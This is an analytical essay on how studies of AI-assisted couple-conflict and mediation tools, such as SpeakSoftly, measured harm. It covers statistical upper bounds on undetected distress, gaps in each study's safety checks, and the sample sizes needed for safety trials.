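Chan and colleagues write that throughout the SpeakSoftly study, "no participants reported experiencing psychological distress". How well this predicts future users' experience depends on how many people could have reported distress.

If taking part would distress 5% of people like these, there would still be a 20% chance that nobody in a group of 31 was distressed, and a 49% chance in a group of 14. It therefore wouldn't be surprising if groups this small reported no distress.

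The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the true rate of harm. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harm would be below 5%.

| Group with no reported distress | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| People in the simulated arguments | 31 | 9% |
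| Couples in the simulated arguments | 16 | 17% |
| People who completed the real-life phase | 14 | 19% |
| Couples who completed the real-life phase | 7 | 35% |

These figures are upper bounds on how much harm the study could have missed by chance, and the true rate could be close to zero. For real quarrels, the data are compatible with distress in as many as one person in five or one couple in three. Researchers would need 59 independent people without an event to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

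Counting people assumes that each person's distress is independent of everyone else's, which is a poor assumption for partners. If Owen found a chat distressing, Ruth was in the same chat and probably did too. The right bound would be 35% if partners always had the same experience, because the 14 people would then provide only seven independent observations, and 19% if their experiences were unrelated. It is probably somewhere in between.

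Couples are also the more natural unit because a conversation that leaves Marcus content and Lena frightened has gone wrong, and recording it as a 50% success makes little sense. Researchers can count a couple as harmed if either partner is. The 35% is then the share of couples in which at least one partner would report distress.

The bounds also assume that everyone who was distressed said so. Some may well not have, because the questionnaire did not ask about distress. If only half of distressed people would have reported it, the upper bound for the 14 people doubles to about 39%. And if one of the three couples who withdrew actually left because of a painful argument, the count would be one distressed couple among the 21 recruited, with an upper bound of 21%.

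The real-life evidence is also limited to 21 quarrels, three from each of the seven couples. That is far too few to reliably include the rare argument in which a tool might do serious damage.

### How other studies looked for harm

Researchers usually find only the kinds of harm they look for, and the studies of these tools checked very different things. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a mediator's message for each of 50 invented disputes, about matters such as noisy dogs and undelivered orders. They then read all the messages for anything harmful or made up.

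| Tool | Evidence on harm | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakSoftly | Participants' reports and individual interviews | No reported distress | No question about distress in the questionnaire |
| Amanda | Researchers' reading of 130 conversations | Three possible safety concerns | No record of harm after the session |
| ConflictLens | Comments from three experts | No measure of harm | None of them practised with a quarrel of their own |
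| GPT-4o as mediator | Researchers' reading of 50 messages | No harmful messages found | Nobody received the messages |
| overit | Safety rating and written comments | Average rating of 6.04 out of 7 | No count of adverse events |
| Telegram chatbot | Questionnaires and joint interviews | Several measures of well-being improved | No measure of negative feelings |

The check by Tan and colleagues is worth copying because it is cheap and puts nobody at risk. None of the 50 messages was harmful, so by the same formula as before, the upper bound on the rate of harmful messages is about 6%, if the disputes are a fair sample of those the tool will be used for. Tan and colleagues caution that their result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. None of the people who wrote or judged the messages had experience in mediation.

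One of their examples shows how much a judgment of safety depends on the reader's idea of harm. One person asks another to delete a picture of them from social media, and the other refuses and mocks them. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred this to a human's message, which said that the picture had to come down because keeping it up without consent was illegal. GPT-4o's suggestion is friendly and would get the picture removed, but it treats a request that the other person should have respected as something to negotiate. If the two were partners and the picture was intimate, a specialist in abuse might well call GPT-4o's message harmful.

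Chun and colleagues asked the three experts who tried ConflictLens about usability, usefulness and realism, but not about harm. The experts used a television scene, so none of them had to reread hurtful messages from their own partners. Even if all three had reported no distress, the upper bound on the rate of distress would be 63%.

The high safety rating for overit is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. People who had talked to the chatbot rated the app's safety at 6.04, but people who had only filled in questionnaires rated it almost as high, at 5.80, so the rating probably reflects a general impression of the app. Only 94 of the 121 people in the chatbot group gave a rating, and the other 27 may have had less pleasant sessions.

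Other results from that trial are more useful for safety. By the seventh day, 35% of the chatbot group and 31% of the control group had dropped out. If the chatbot had been driving away many upset people, the gap would probably have been larger. Distress fell at least slightly for 85% of those who remained in the chatbot group, compared with 69% of the controls. The other 15% in the chatbot group stayed the same or got worse. Menzel and colleagues don't separate the two, though that distinction matters most for safety.

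In written comments, some users said they found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, and some described the session as intense or said they needed time afterwards to process it. Menzel and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the chatbot's tone and interpret the intensity as a sign of emotional engagement. They may be right, since questioning a painful belief is rarely pleasant. A follow-up question a week later about whether the session had made anything worse would have helped distinguish useful discomfort from harm.

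Jiang and colleagues measured feelings with a standard questionnaire but left out its negative half. If someone felt both inspired and ashamed after revealing something private, the study would have recorded only the inspiration. The researchers did measure sharing out of guilt or pressure, which is close to a measure of harm, and it fell with all three versions of the chatbot. But they interviewed partners together, and few people will say in front of a partner that they regret what they shared.

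Chan and colleagues may already have better evidence about safety than they published. After every session, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the relationship had become more distant or closer, weaker or stronger, and sadder or happier. A score below 4 means things got worse. The paper reports medians and spreads for these answers combined, but not how many people scored below 4 after a session. That count would be easy to produce and more informative than the absence of spontaneous complaints.

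Some harms would not look like distress. One SpeakSoftly participant worried that detailed suggestions might make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". In interviews held before the program existed, a man said that restraining himself during quarrels made him feel wronged, and that he gave up because he got nothing in return. If a tool made Owen keep his complaints to himself every week, its measures of verbal aggression would improve, and he might be very unlikely to call that an adverse event.

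### Safeguards that ran together

Even if the SpeakSoftly study was harmless, it would still be unclear whether its safeguards were the reason, because Chan and colleagues applied them as a package.

| Safeguard | When it applied | Did anyone compare it with its absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic calibration | All simulated arguments | No |
| One-day gap | Between all simulated arguments | No |
| Reminders to pause | Three of the four simulated arguments, and all real quarrels in the program | Yes, but only for benefit |
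| Prompt constraints | Whenever the model was in use | No |
| Freedom to go elsewhere | Real quarrels | No |
| Immediate reporting | Real quarrels | No |

The reminders are the exception because each couple had one argument without them. The versions that suggested a rewording got better ratings than that session on several measures of benefit. But nobody reported distress with or without the reminders, so the comparison can't show whether they prevent it.

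Comparing the simulated and real arguments also can't test topic calibration. Only the simulated arguments used calibration, but almost everything else differed too. In the real arguments, couples chose when to argue, no researcher timed them, and more than half of the participants had left. Again, no distress was reported in either phase, so there was none to compare.

The clean record has at least three possible explanations. The safeguards may have worked, the couples may have been in little danger to begin with, or some distress may have gone unreported. All three could be partly true, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

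Combining safeguards was the right way to protect the participants. Nobody should run a study in which half the couples get the most explosive subjects to see what happens. But researchers can vary the less critical safeguards while keeping the rest in place for everyone. They could, for instance, give half the couples a skip button that stays disabled for five seconds, and independently give half of them shorter advice. This is a factorial design, and it makes four groups:

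| | Immediate skip button | Five-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Long advice | Group A | Group B |
| Short advice | Group C | Group D |

The researchers compare A and C with B and D to judge the delay, and A and B with C and D to judge the advice. Every couple counts in both comparisons, so testing two safeguards takes about as many couples as testing one, unless one safeguard's effect depends heavily on the other.

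Researchers can test some safeguards without a randomised trial. They can check an abuse screen against a detailed interview, and they can run a prompt constraint on thousands of invented messages, including threats, before any couple uses the tool. These tests show whether a safeguard does its immediate job, but researchers need to study many couples to learn whether it reduces the number of people harmed.

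### How large a safety trial would have to be

Suppose that 10% of people have an adverse event during a month with a conflict tool, and that a new safeguard would halve this to 5%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

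n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The chosen threshold and power determine the first bracket. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in total. That is nearly 28 times the number of people who provided SpeakSoftly's main results.

This figure assumes that people's outcomes are independent, which would suit a tool such as Amanda that only one partner uses. With a shared chat like SpeakSoftly, researchers have to randomise couples because both partners are in the same argument. They then multiply the number of people by 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how alike partners' outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

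| Similarity of partners' outcomes (ρ) | People per group | Couples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 215 |
| 0.5 | 645 | about 325 |
| 1 | 860 | 430 |

Dropout also increases the number of couples a study needs to recruit. If a third of the couples dropped out, as a third of the participants did in the break-up trial, a study with a similarity of 0.5 would have to start with about 480 couples per group. Keeping everyone in the analysis doesn't solve this, because researchers can't count events among people they can't reach.

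The sample size needed also depends on how common the event is. If researchers counted something milder, such as either partner feeling worse about the relationship the next day, the rate might be 30%, and showing that a safeguard halves it would take about 120 independent observations per group. Showing a reduction in a serious harm from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 people per group, before any adjustment for couples.

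A university laboratory could run the study of milder harm, but it would have to show that milder harm predicts serious harm. This is doubtful for coercive control, where a frightened partner may report a pleasant evening. Only a company with a very large number of users could run the study of serious harm. Twitter's experiment with prompts before offensive posts shows that a platform can randomise a small design change among its users. A chatbot company could similarly test asking users about their safety before giving break-up advice, provided that it gave everyone any safeguard already proven to work. It would also need a way to learn what happened after the conversation ended, including to the partner who never opened the app.
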